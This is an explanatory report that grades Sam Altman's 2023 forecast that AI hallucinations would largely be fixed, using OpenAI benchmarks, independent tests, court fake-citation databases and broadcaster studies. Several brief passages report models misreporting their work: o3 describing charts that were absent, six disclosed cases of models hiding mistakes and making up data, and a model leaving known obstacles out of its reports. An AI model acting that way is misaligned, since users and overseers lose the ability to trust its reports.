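# Sam Altman's June 2023 forecast about AI hallucinations, and how it turned out

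## What Altman said in Delhi and how to grade it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are computer programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. A chatbot's answers are often correct, but sometimes it presents a plausible but false statement as true. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. For example, a chatbot might invent a court case or give the wrong date of birth for a real person.

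In June 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, forecast that the company would get the hallucination problem to a far better place within about two years, or by about June 2025. In a later paraphrase, hallucinations would be "largely fixed" by then. Altman didn't use those words, so a fair grade has to start from his original statement.

### The exchange at IIIT Delhi

Altman made the forecast in answer to a question from Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology Delhi (IIIT Delhi). Bagler had worked for years with India's hotel management institutes to get AI systems to invent South Asian recipes, including new versions of biryani. One wrong ingredient can make such a dish inedible. In *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*, Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press (2023) described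 Bagler telling Altman in a crowded auditorium that people could perhaps put up with hallucinations in ChatGPT for now, but that a hallucinated recipe was "a serious problem". Bagler then asked Altman for his view.

Altman replied that he thought OpenAI would get the problem "to a much, much better place". He estimated that this would take "a year and a half, two years", adding "Something like that", and predicted that "at that point we won't still talk about these". He also mentioned "a balance between creativity and perfect accuracy" and said the model "will need to learn when you want one or the other". O'Brien described Altman's answer as optimistic, "if not an outright commitment".

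The talk took place on Thursday, 8 June 2023. Several press reports carry the date 9 June, but The Quint's *From Modi's Office to IIIT Delhi, How ChatGPT Boss Sam Altman's India Visit Went* puts the session on the 8th. Business Today (2023) also placed it on the Thursday, after Altman had met Prime Minister Narendra Modi. A notice from Modi's office on PMIndia (2023), which quotes a tweet of 9 June, dates that meeting to "yesterday".

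OpenAI (2023) had opened registration to the public and the media, so many people heard the answer, and their accounts differ. The next day Basheer (2023), in *"We Will Fix the Hallucination Problem," Says Sam Altman*, quoted him as saying, "We will fix the hallucination problem; may take a year or two." Analytics Drift's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Participates in Fireside AI Talk at IIIT-Delhi* reports that he needed roughly a year "to perfect the model". A short item by Paul (2023), *AI hallucination problem is real, working to improve it*, which condenses a Hindustan Times report, gives no date for a fix and reports only that the problem is "real" and that OpenAI is working on it. In Paul's version Altman also speaks of balancing creativity and accuracy and of trying to "minimise the latter", which would mean making ChatGPT less accurate and is surely someone's mistake.

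O'Brien reports that Altman also joked at the event, to laughter, that he probably trusts ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Similarly, Das (2023), in *Keep Your Powder Dry*, quoted this line in different words and took it for a "rather bizarre confession".

O'Brien's wording is the most trustworthy, although it appeared almost eight weeks after the talk. It is the fullest version and keeps the hesitations of speech, while the others read like notes tidied up afterwards. A recording probably exists, because the organisers' blurb, which survives as a repost in AIPressRoom's *A Conversation With OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman*, reads like a video caption. But no transcript appears to be public, so O'Brien's Associated Press text is the best record. The choice of text matters because "fix" and "perfect" are considerably stronger claims than "a much, much better place". Of these reports,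 only O'Brien's includes the sentence about no longer talking about hallucinations, so that part of the forecast depends on one reporter's account.

### What the reply commits Altman to

Altman predicted that hallucinations would improve a lot and that talk about them would end. Both predictions have the same timeframe, since "at that point" refers back to the year and a half or two years. He gave no numerical target for either.

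"Much better" also needs a starting point, and the natural one is GPT-4, which OpenAI had introduced three months earlier. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding "open domain" hallucinations, which are false claims about the world made without reference to a particular input. It scored 29 points higher at avoiding "closed domain" hallucinations, where a model adds information that isn't in a text it should stick to. Models were already improving when Altman spoke, so it was fairly safe to predict some further progress, but riskier to predict that people would stop talking about hallucinations.

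Altman's remark about creativity and accuracy gets no grade because it describes a condition of the forecast. For the forecast to come true, a model has to be able to invent freely when a user wants a story and stick to the facts when a user wants a fact. If models failed to learn this, they would make false statements in factual answers, which would already count against the forecast. The remark also has no date of its own, and it is hard to think of a result that would count against it.

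It does narrow the scope a little. Made-up details in a short story that a user asked for are not a failure, and some customers liked them. Shane Orlick, president of the marketing-software company Jasper AI, told O'Brien that hallucinations were "actually an added bonus". The remark doesn't quite fit Bagler's question, though, because a cook who asks for a new biryani wants an answer that is both inventive and accurate.

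### What others said at the time

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, disagreed most sharply in the same article. "This isn't fixable," she said. She argued that a language model only models how likely different strings of words are, so it makes everything up, and when a reader finds the result correct, "that is by chance". She allowed that developers might tune the models to be right more often, but said the remaining errors would probably be in obscure matters, where readers have more trouble noticing them.

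This is compatible with much of what Altman said. If models came to be wrong far less often but still failed in obscure cases, both Altman's prediction of a "much, much better place" and Bender's claim that the problem is unfixable would hold. They disagree about whether the problem would shrink so much that people stopped mentioning it.

Daniela Amodei, president of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, made a milder version of Bender's point. She said every model at the time hallucinated because models are "really just sort of designed to predict the next word", and some of those predictions will be inaccurate. Both arguments rely on next-word prediction, which is all a base model has learned after pretraining, the first stage of training. In a later stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant and can also work on its truthfulness. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai,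 Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that several post-training techniques reduce hallucinations. How far such methods could go was an open question in 2023, and neither argument included an estimate.

O'Brien counted Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, among the techno-optimists. In a blog post that July, Gates had said he was optimistic that, over time, "AI models can be taught to distinguish fact from fiction", and he cited a 2022 OpenAI paper as promising work. The post as a whole was more guarded, and *What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI* (Henshall, 2023) quoted its view that the future of AI is neither as grim nor as rosy as some people think. No outcome can refute a forecast that says only "over time". Of all the people in O'Brien's article, only Altman gave a date, which is to his credit and makes his forecast possible to grade.

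### Three tests and a deadline

The reply is loose, so we should settle the standards for grading it before looking at results. A hallucination rate here is the share of claims, responses or questions on which a model hallucinates.

The weak test is whether OpenAI's hallucination rates fell after June 2023. Anyone who had extended the trend from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have predicted that they would.

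The middle test, that the rates fell greatly by the deadline, is the closest to Altman's own phrase. He gave no figure, but a fall of a few percentage points would hardly fit "much, much", while a fall by half or more on the same measure probably would.

The strong test is that by the deadline OpenAI had largely fixed the problem and people no longer discussed it. The second half comes from Altman's "we won't still talk about these". The first half is based more on the looser press versions and the later paraphrase, so failing it counts less against the forecast than failing the middle test. Either half could also be true without the other, since people may get bored with a common fault or go on arguing about a rare one. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives a reason to expect that people will keep arguing even if hallucinations become rare. It says hallucinations can become more dangerous as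 models become more truthful, because users come to trust the models and rely on answers they would once have checked.

The deadline is a window from December 2024 to June 2025, eighteen to twenty-four months after the talk. GPT-5, the model for which OpenAI reported some of its largest reductions, came out about two months after that window closed, on 7 August 2025, the date on OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The public could not use GPT-5 in June 2025, so it cannot show that OpenAI met the date. On a strict reading, the middle test therefore depends on the models that GPT-5 replaced, chiefly GPT-4o and o3. But "something like that" leaves some room, and two months is a small miss in a two-year forecast, so GPT-5 still counts as evidence about whether the improvement arrived a little late.

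### What counts as a hallucination, and out of how many

Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They mention another common definition, under which a hallucination is any output without a basis in the training data or the prompt. A lucky guess at a stranger's birthday is a hallucination only under the second definition, because it is true but has no basis. OpenAI tests for false statements, so this report uses the first definition. It covers statements that contradict the outside world and also those that contradict the prompt, such as a miscount of the letters in a word the user has typed.

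A model can also abstain, which means giving a response with no specific answer, such as "I don't know". Models do not reliably abstain even when asked to. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, with abstentions counted as not correct. The usual scoring method, binary grading, gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so a model that says "I don't know" scores the same as one that answers wrongly.

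OpenAI's SimpleQA test, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), has 4,326 short questions, each with a single right answer. One question is who received a certain engineering award in 2010. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wrong answers count as incorrect even when hedged, so a response that names the right footballer but adds that another may also have scored is marked incorrect.

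SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. An error rate on SimpleQA therefore doesn't show how often ChatGPT errs in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues also left open whether a model that does well on short answers will do well on long ones.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two small models, o4-mini and its GPT-5 successor gpt-5-thinking-mini, on this test. Both are reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Neither could search the web. The first three rows below give OpenAI's figures per 100 questions, and the other rows are calculated from those figures by division.

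| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong answers | 26 | 75 |
| Abstentions | 52 | 1 |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, out of attempted answers | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

The older model, o4-mini, is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, 24 to 22, but it does worse on all three error rates. From o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini, the error rate fell by about two thirds as a share of all questions, but by only a little over a quarter as a share of attempted answers. The same 200 outcomes would therefore meet a "fell by half" standard on the first measure but not the second.

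Gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the older model because it declined to answer 51 more of them. It also gave two fewer right answers, so the improvement didn't come from knowing more. This is a gain for a user who would rather get no answer than a false one. But when the newer model did answer these questions, it was still wrong more often than right.

All three denominators are in use, sometimes for rates with the same name. If C is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong answers and A the number of abstentions, *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as W / (C + W + A), as OpenAI does on SimpleQA. It separately reports W / (C + W) as the error rate among answered questions. Wei and colleagues give the complement, C / (C + W), as "correct given attempted". Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*,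 a test of 6,000 questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, use W / (W + A), with partly correct answers added to the denominator. Their version measures how often a model that doesn't have the right answer gives a wrong one instead of abstaining.

Readers can mistake a low figure of this last kind for the chance that an answer is wrong. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26% on AA-Omniscience, with an accuracy of 16%. The 26% applies to the 84% of questions it didn't answer correctly, so it gave about 22 wrong answers and 16 right ones per 100 questions.

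A model that refused every question would be useless, but its hallucination rate, as a share of all questions, would be zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that such a model would have come fourth out of 36 on their main index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Any report of a hallucination rate therefore has to include accuracy, or at least the share of questions attempted.

The error rate for longer answers also depends on whether one counts claims or whole responses. OpenAI reported both for its production-traffic test, which checks factual claims in answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. It gave the share of claims with a minor or major error and the share of responses with at least one major error. These can differ widely. If each response contained 20 claims, and each claim independently had a 2% chance of being false, about a third of responses would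 contain at least one falsehood. OpenAI also ran this test with browsing, which lets the model search and read the web while answering, whereas its SimpleQA figures come from models without it. The *GPT-5 System Card* uses "hallucination rate" for the share of false claims in the production-traffic test and the share of wrong answers in SimpleQA, so a lower rate on ChatGPT traffic than on SimpleQA is not evidence of progress.

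## Hallucination rates from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and after

### The starting level in 2023

It is hard to say how often GPT-4 hallucinated when Altman made his forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows that the model outscored GPT-3.5 on factuality tests, but OpenAI designed those tests to provoke errors, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT misled ordinary users.

References are easier to check, because anyone can look up whether an article exists. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), William Walters and Esther Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 resulting references. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's cited works that didn't exist. Of GPT-4's references to real works, 24% contained a substantive error, so about 38% of all its references were either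 fabricated or substantively wrong.

The best way to measure the change since June 2023 would be to run a model from that year and a later one on the same test. OpenAI's GPT-5 comparisons go back only to GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, so they leave out any progress OpenAI made in the first eleven months after the forecast.

SimpleQA can't fill that gap, because it includes only questions that OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, had got wrong at least once. GPT-4 would naturally do badly on these questions, and a different model could score higher without knowing more overall.

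### OpenAI's models at the deadline

OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, in April 2025, within the window Altman had forecast. On PersonQA, its test of questions about people, OpenAI found that o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for o1, an earlier reasoning model.

According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*, OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more correct claims and more false ones. This is consistent with o3 being the most accurate of the three models. But it doesn't explain why o3 made so many claims it couldn't support, and OpenAI conceded that "more research is needed to understand the cause of this result".

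PersonQA covers only one kind of question. The production-traffic test is closer to what ChatGPT's users saw. OpenAI had a separate AI model with web access pick out the factual claims in each response and look for minor and major errors. The results below come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Production traffic, browsing on | GPT-4o | o3 | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
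|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with a minor or major error | 12.9% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| Responses with at least one major error | 20.6% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 4.8% |
| Correct claims per response | 6.8 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 7.2 |

OpenAI tested the latest versions of GPT-4o and o3, so the first two columns are a good guide to what users had around the deadline. For both models, about one claim in eight was wrong and about one response in five contained a major error, even with web access. These rates suggest that OpenAI had not largely fixed the problem.

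The AI grader also made mistakes. When OpenAI had people judge the same claims independently, they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. That is a modest rate, because if 13% of claims are wrong, a grader that approved everything would agree with a perfect checker 87% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did, which is somewhat reassuring, although OpenAI was judging its own tool. The differences between models are more trustworthy than each model's error rate, because OpenAI graded all four in the same way.

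### What GPT-5 changed

GPT-5 is a system of several models. The fast model, gpt-5-main, replaced GPT-4o, and the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, replaced o3. The share of wrong claims fell by 26% from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main and by 65% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. The share of responses with a major error fell further, by 44% and 78% respectively.

Some of gpt-5-main's improvement came from making fewer claims, which left fewer chances for error. Its responses contained 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o's. This explains much less of the improvement in gpt-5-thinking, which made 7.2 correct claims per response, compared with 7.7 for o3. By a rough calculation from the table, false claims fell from about 1.1 per response with o3 to 0.3 with gpt-5-thinking.

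How much of this improvement a user noticed depended on the router, the part of GPT-5 that picks a model for each question. The rates for gpt-5-thinking fell by more than half, but the fast model's fell by less than half on both measures. OpenAI says the fast model answers most questions, so most answers in ChatGPT got the smaller improvement.

The fall was even larger on a test that OpenAI counts as a measure of deception. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, so a model should reply that there is no chart to look at. Describing a missing chart is also hallucination by any ordinary definition. The o3 model gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time, and gpt-5-thinking did so 9% of the time.

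However, OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with missing inputs and rewarded it for responding that it couldn't do them, so the test measures behavior that the training had targeted. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set that includes vague and unanswerable questions. gpt-5-thinking abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, up from 44% for o3.

### Results without browsing

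ChatGPT can browse by default, but many programs that developers build on OpenAI's models don't use browsing. Those programs depend on what the model learned in training. OpenAI tested that knowledge with SimpleQA and with prompts from LongFact and FActScore, two public tests of longer answers. LongFact consists of questions, written by a language model, that call for detail about broad concepts or specific objects such as people and places. FActScore's prompts are requests for biographies of notable people.

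OpenAI used o3 to grade the longer answers. The model listed the factual claims in each answer, then checked them on the web in batches of ten and marked each as true, false or unsure. The rates for these answers come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

| Browsing off | GPT-4o | o3 | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, right answers out of all questions | 44% | 54% | 46% | 55% |
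| SimpleQA, wrong answers out of all questions | 52% | 46% | 47% | 40% |
| LongFact concepts, wrong claims | 0.9% | 5.9% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| LongFact objects, wrong claims | 1.1% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| FActScore biographies, wrong claims | 5.6% | 24.2% | 6.9% | 3.7% |

GPT-5 improved only slightly on SimpleQA. The share of wrong answers fell by five percentage points from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main and by six from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. Accuracy rose by only one point from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, so most of the six-point drop came from declining to answer more often.

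Even this small gain didn't last in ChatGPT's default model. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated that model, mainly to improve its responses to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the updated model answered 44% of questions correctly and 52% incorrectly, the same as GPT-4o. A difference of two or three points on this test doesn't mean much, since the addendum reports 49% wrong answers for the August version while the original system card reports 47% for gpt-5-main. Still, four months after the deadline, the default model was no better than GPT-4o at recalling obscure facts.

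More surprisingly, on the tests of longer answers, GPT-5 mostly reversed a deterioration that had come with o3. In presenting GPT-5, OpenAI stressed that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, and the table confirms this. But o3 is a favorable comparison, because the older GPT-4o had error rates between a seventh and a quarter of o3's. Gpt-5-main did about as well as GPT-4o, though slightly worse on biographies, and gpt-5-thinking beat GPT-4o only on biographies.

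o3 may have scored poorly partly because of the length of its answers. The share of claims that are false does not adjust for how many claims a model makes, and a model that writes a longer biography has to include more obscure details. Favouritism by the grader is unlikely to explain the result, because o3 was itself the grader.

Browsing greatly reduced some of these rates. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, o3's error rate on biographies is 5.7%, down from 24.2% without the web, and gpt-5-thinking's is 1.0%, down from 3.7%. On LongFact's broad concepts, o3's rate fell only from 5.9% to 4.5%, and o4-mini's rose from 2.3% to 3.1%. So browsing helps most with specific facts about individual people. It does not make up for using a weaker model, since gpt-5-thinking without the web made fewer errors than o3 with it on all three sets.

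Figures from different tests don't form a trend, because even one model's error rate varies widely between tests. GPT-4o's was 0.9% on LongFact's concepts, 5.6% on biographies, 12.9% on production traffic and 52% on SimpleQA. The prompts probably explain much of this range. In a long answer about a broad concept, a model can choose what to mention and keep to what it knows, whereas a SimpleQA question requires one difficult fact. The tests also differ in whether they count claims or questions, and in whether the model can browse. GPT-4 invented 18% of its references in a 2023 test, and 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were false in a 2025 test. These figures measure different things, so they aren't evidence that hallucinations fell by three quarters.

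### Where rates stand in late 2026

OpenAI's production-traffic figures don't always match from one report to the next. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2 in December. According to AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, OpenAI had reported in August that 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong, but now put the figure at 1.1%. The reported share of its responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI had probably changed the prompts or the grading.

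Comparisons within the December figures are safer, and they show uneven progress. GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5, with 1.5% of claims wrong and a major error in 8.8% of responses. These rates fell to 0.8% and 5.8% with GPT-5.2.

In 2026 OpenAI reported results on a harder test, which uses ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for a factual error. The test measures how often a model's response contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model that July, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, made substantially fewer errors than Sol. The difference was especially clear at settings where the model answers quickly with little reasoning.

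OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose cases where earlier models went wrong. That choice may also favor the newer models, as with SimpleQA. To estimate error rates in ordinary use, OpenAI simulated Sol's release by having it rewrite the last response in past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI described the overall rate of fabricated facts as very low, but said the model judging this category was less precise than its other judges.

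OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports better-known scores of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark." The page also describes Astra as three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, which is almost exactly the ratio of the two scores. The benchmark therefore seems to cover statements about a model's own capabilities, and probably has little to do with factual errors.

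OpenAI also changed the scores on launch day to 2% and 9.4% and then changed them back, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, complained that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items, which is another reason not to rely heavily on this benchmark.

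OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. The AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Such an omission can mislead a user as badly as a false statement, but it isn't a hallucination in the sense used here.

The best outside evidence on OpenAI's recent models comes from a test called AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues had an AI agent write the test's difficult questions from academic and industry sources in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to give a correct answer.

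Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which was released eight weeks later. The rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it didn't have the right one. Sol, OpenAI's flagship model three years after Altman's forecast, hardly ever abstained in such cases, while Astra did so about half the time. Astra's accuracy was also four points higher, so there were fewer questions it didn't answer correctly. Together, the two changes cut wrong answers as a share of all questions by at least 44%.

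In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so newer scores aren't comparable with the 92% and 51%. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% and the highest net score (right answers minus wrong ones), at 54. That implies about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions, the rest being abstentions and partial answers. Google, not OpenAI, has built a model that answers most of these questions correctly and seldom gives a wrong answer.

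## Whether people stopped talking about hallucinations

### The talk in spring 2025

Altman's second prediction was that after a year and a half or two years "we won't still talk about these". On 4 June 2025, four days short of two years after he spoke in Delhi, the news site Axios published *Why AI is still making things up*. The article argues that AI companies could do more about hallucinations but put speed and scale first, and mentions researchers who think nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

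Hallucinations were in the news several times that spring. A report from the US health department under Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had just turned out to cite studies that don't exist, and experts found signs that someone had used OpenAI's tools on it. A week earlier, the Chicago Sun-Times had printed a summer reading list that credited real authors with made-up books. The New York Times had suggested that hallucination rates were getting worse as models got smarter. Tim Sanders, an executive fellow at Harvard Business School, disputed that article, telling Axios that o3 hallucinates more because it takes "more swings at the plate", which is close to OpenAI's own explanation that o3 makes more claims.

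Altman was still talking about hallucinations too. On OpenAI's new podcast that June, he said it was interesting how much people trust ChatGPT "because, like, AI hallucinates". According to NDTV's *Don't Trust That Much*, he added, "It should be the tech that you don't trust that much."

The "we" in Altman's forecast could mean the public, the AI industry or only the people in the auditorium. Altman himself brought up hallucinations on the podcast at the very end of the forecast period, which counts against even the narrowest reading. He may have meant only that hallucinations would become a minor topic, but that didn't happen either. In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, who teaches law and data analysis at the business school HEC Paris, began a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) quotes him as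 saying that for the first six months he had "something like four or five interviews a week". The forecast's deadline fell within those six months.

So the second prediction failed. That is weak evidence about the first one, because public attention doesn't follow error rates closely. An invented reading list in a newspaper is more newsworthy than a drop in the error rate. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, *GPT-5 Is Here*, a post in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, called the drop in hallucinations the most important improvement and complained that no one else was emphasizing it. People in the writer's Twitter feed were instead discussing mistakes in OpenAI's launch graphs and when human-level AI might arrive.

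People kept talking about hallucinations after GPT-5, although the emphasis changed. OpenAI published its paper on the causes of hallucination in September 2025. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a year later the company disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) acknowledges that AI tools "might be hallucinating less" but warns that the remaining errors are harder to notice. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, told Axios that fewer hallucinations didn't comfort him, since most of an iceberg is under water. The article also mentions that the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotes in a book about how AI reshapes reality. OpenAI had predicted something like this in 2023, when it warned that people would check a more truthful model less often.

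### Invented citations in court

On 22 June 2023, two weeks after Altman's talk, Manhattan federal judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers who had filed a brief full of court cases made up by ChatGPT. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, got so much publicity that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison expected it to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. In May 2025, after seeing Charlotin's database, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

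Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, typically fake citations. It also includes some decisions where a party alleged AI use but the court didn't confirm it. Many entries involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers, and many of those cases ended with a warning rather than a punishment.

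The database was still small at the deadline. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reports 129 cases in 12 countries at around the end of May 2025, more than 30 of which Charlotin had added that month. A French headline of 1 July, included in Charlotin's list of his press coverage, gives 160. By 29 December the total was 712, with about 90% of the decisions written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had reached 2,334, nearly fifteen times the July 2025 figure. A separate British tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

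Langham (2026) breaks down Charlotin's American entries by year: 11 in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 up to late July. Some of the jump from 2024 to 2025 must come from people looking harder. Charlotin had no database before April 2025, so he had to find the earlier cases after the fact, and judges and opposing lawyers who have read about fake citations are more likely to check for them.

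The number of cases began to fall in 2026. Robert reports 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth as of 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

The decline may be smaller than it looks. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only 712 at the end of December 2025. Charlotin must have found more than 200 older cases since then, and he'll probably find more from the recent quarters too. Courts also take time to rule, so a decision from the autumn can concern a brief written in the spring with an older model.

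It's also hard to say how many of these cases involve OpenAI's models. The legal-data company Vaquill downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted 587 American entries involving lawyers. Only 117 name a tool, and about 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model. Others name products sold specifically to lawyers, such as CoCounsel. These cases are therefore better evidence that hallucinations still cause trouble than that OpenAI in particular failed to reduce them.

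### Wrong answers about the news

Court records include only errors that someone caught. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, instead checked a set of ordinary answers, good and bad. They happened to do so right at the deadline, between 24 May and 10 June 2025.

Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from ones audiences had asked, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it attributed opinions to the broadcaster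 that the broadcaster hadn't expressed.

EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. This is the figure most often quoted, but it isn't a hallucination rate, because it includes sourcing and context problems, which an answer can have without containing a false statement. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, which includes answers that gave no source, and 14% lacked important context.

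The accuracy ratings are closer to what Altman was talking about. Across all four assistants, 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems, including misquotations. The journalists found factual errors that could materially mislead a reader in 135 of ChatGPT's 678 answers, also 20%. On 28 May, for example, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Pope Francis was the current head of the Catholic Church, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him.

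ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o at the time. In OpenAI's test on production traffic, almost exactly the same share of GPT-4o's responses, 20.6%, had a major error. The match is partly luck, since the questions and standards differed. Still, both tests gave ChatGPT access to the web, and journalists and OpenAI's automated grader separately found about one answer in five seriously wrong.

The broadcasters aren't neutral, because they want AI companies to give publishers more control over their content, and the journalists were often judging how an assistant had handled their own outlet's work. Hiding the assistants' names makes comparisons between products fairer, but it doesn't correct for journalists being strict with all of them. On the other hand, the organizers did not choose questions to trip up the assistants, and they set the questions well in advance, which kept out some of the fast-moving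 stories that assistants handle worst.

The BBC had run a smaller version of the study in December 2024, the month Altman's window opened, so its two rounds span almost the whole window. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, mostly because of Gemini, while ChatGPT did not improve. ChatGPT's result is weaker evidence against progress than it seems, because it used GPT-4o in both rounds and the four assistants together gave only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

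The assistants also hardly ever declined to answer. Across all 3,113 questions, including extra ones that some broadcasters added, they refused 17 times.

These results no longer describe the current products. By October 2025 the free version of ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026), which covers the EBU's appeal for rules on AI-generated news, still relies on the 45% figure. An old result can keep people talking about a problem after the models behind it are gone, which is another reason not to judge the error rate by the amount of talk.

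### More users and more errors

Some people who used these models heavily had stopped noticing hallucinations. In *GPT-5*, published on the day of the model's release, Willison (2025) wrote that he hadn't spotted one in two weeks of early access, and that he had recently had the same experience with o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. After readers objected, he explained that he meant confident false statements about the world, such as naming the wrong winner of a sporting event, and not mistakes in general, which the models made "all the time". He also agreed that he avoids prompts likely to cause trouble, like asking a model without web search for citations.

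Willison's experience with o3 suggests that an expert can use an error-prone model for weeks without running into its errors. Without web access, about a quarter of that model's claims in biographies were false. People preparing a court case without a lawyer are likely to ask for the kind of citation that Willison avoids, and by Vaquill's count they account for 885 of the database's 1,492 American entries.

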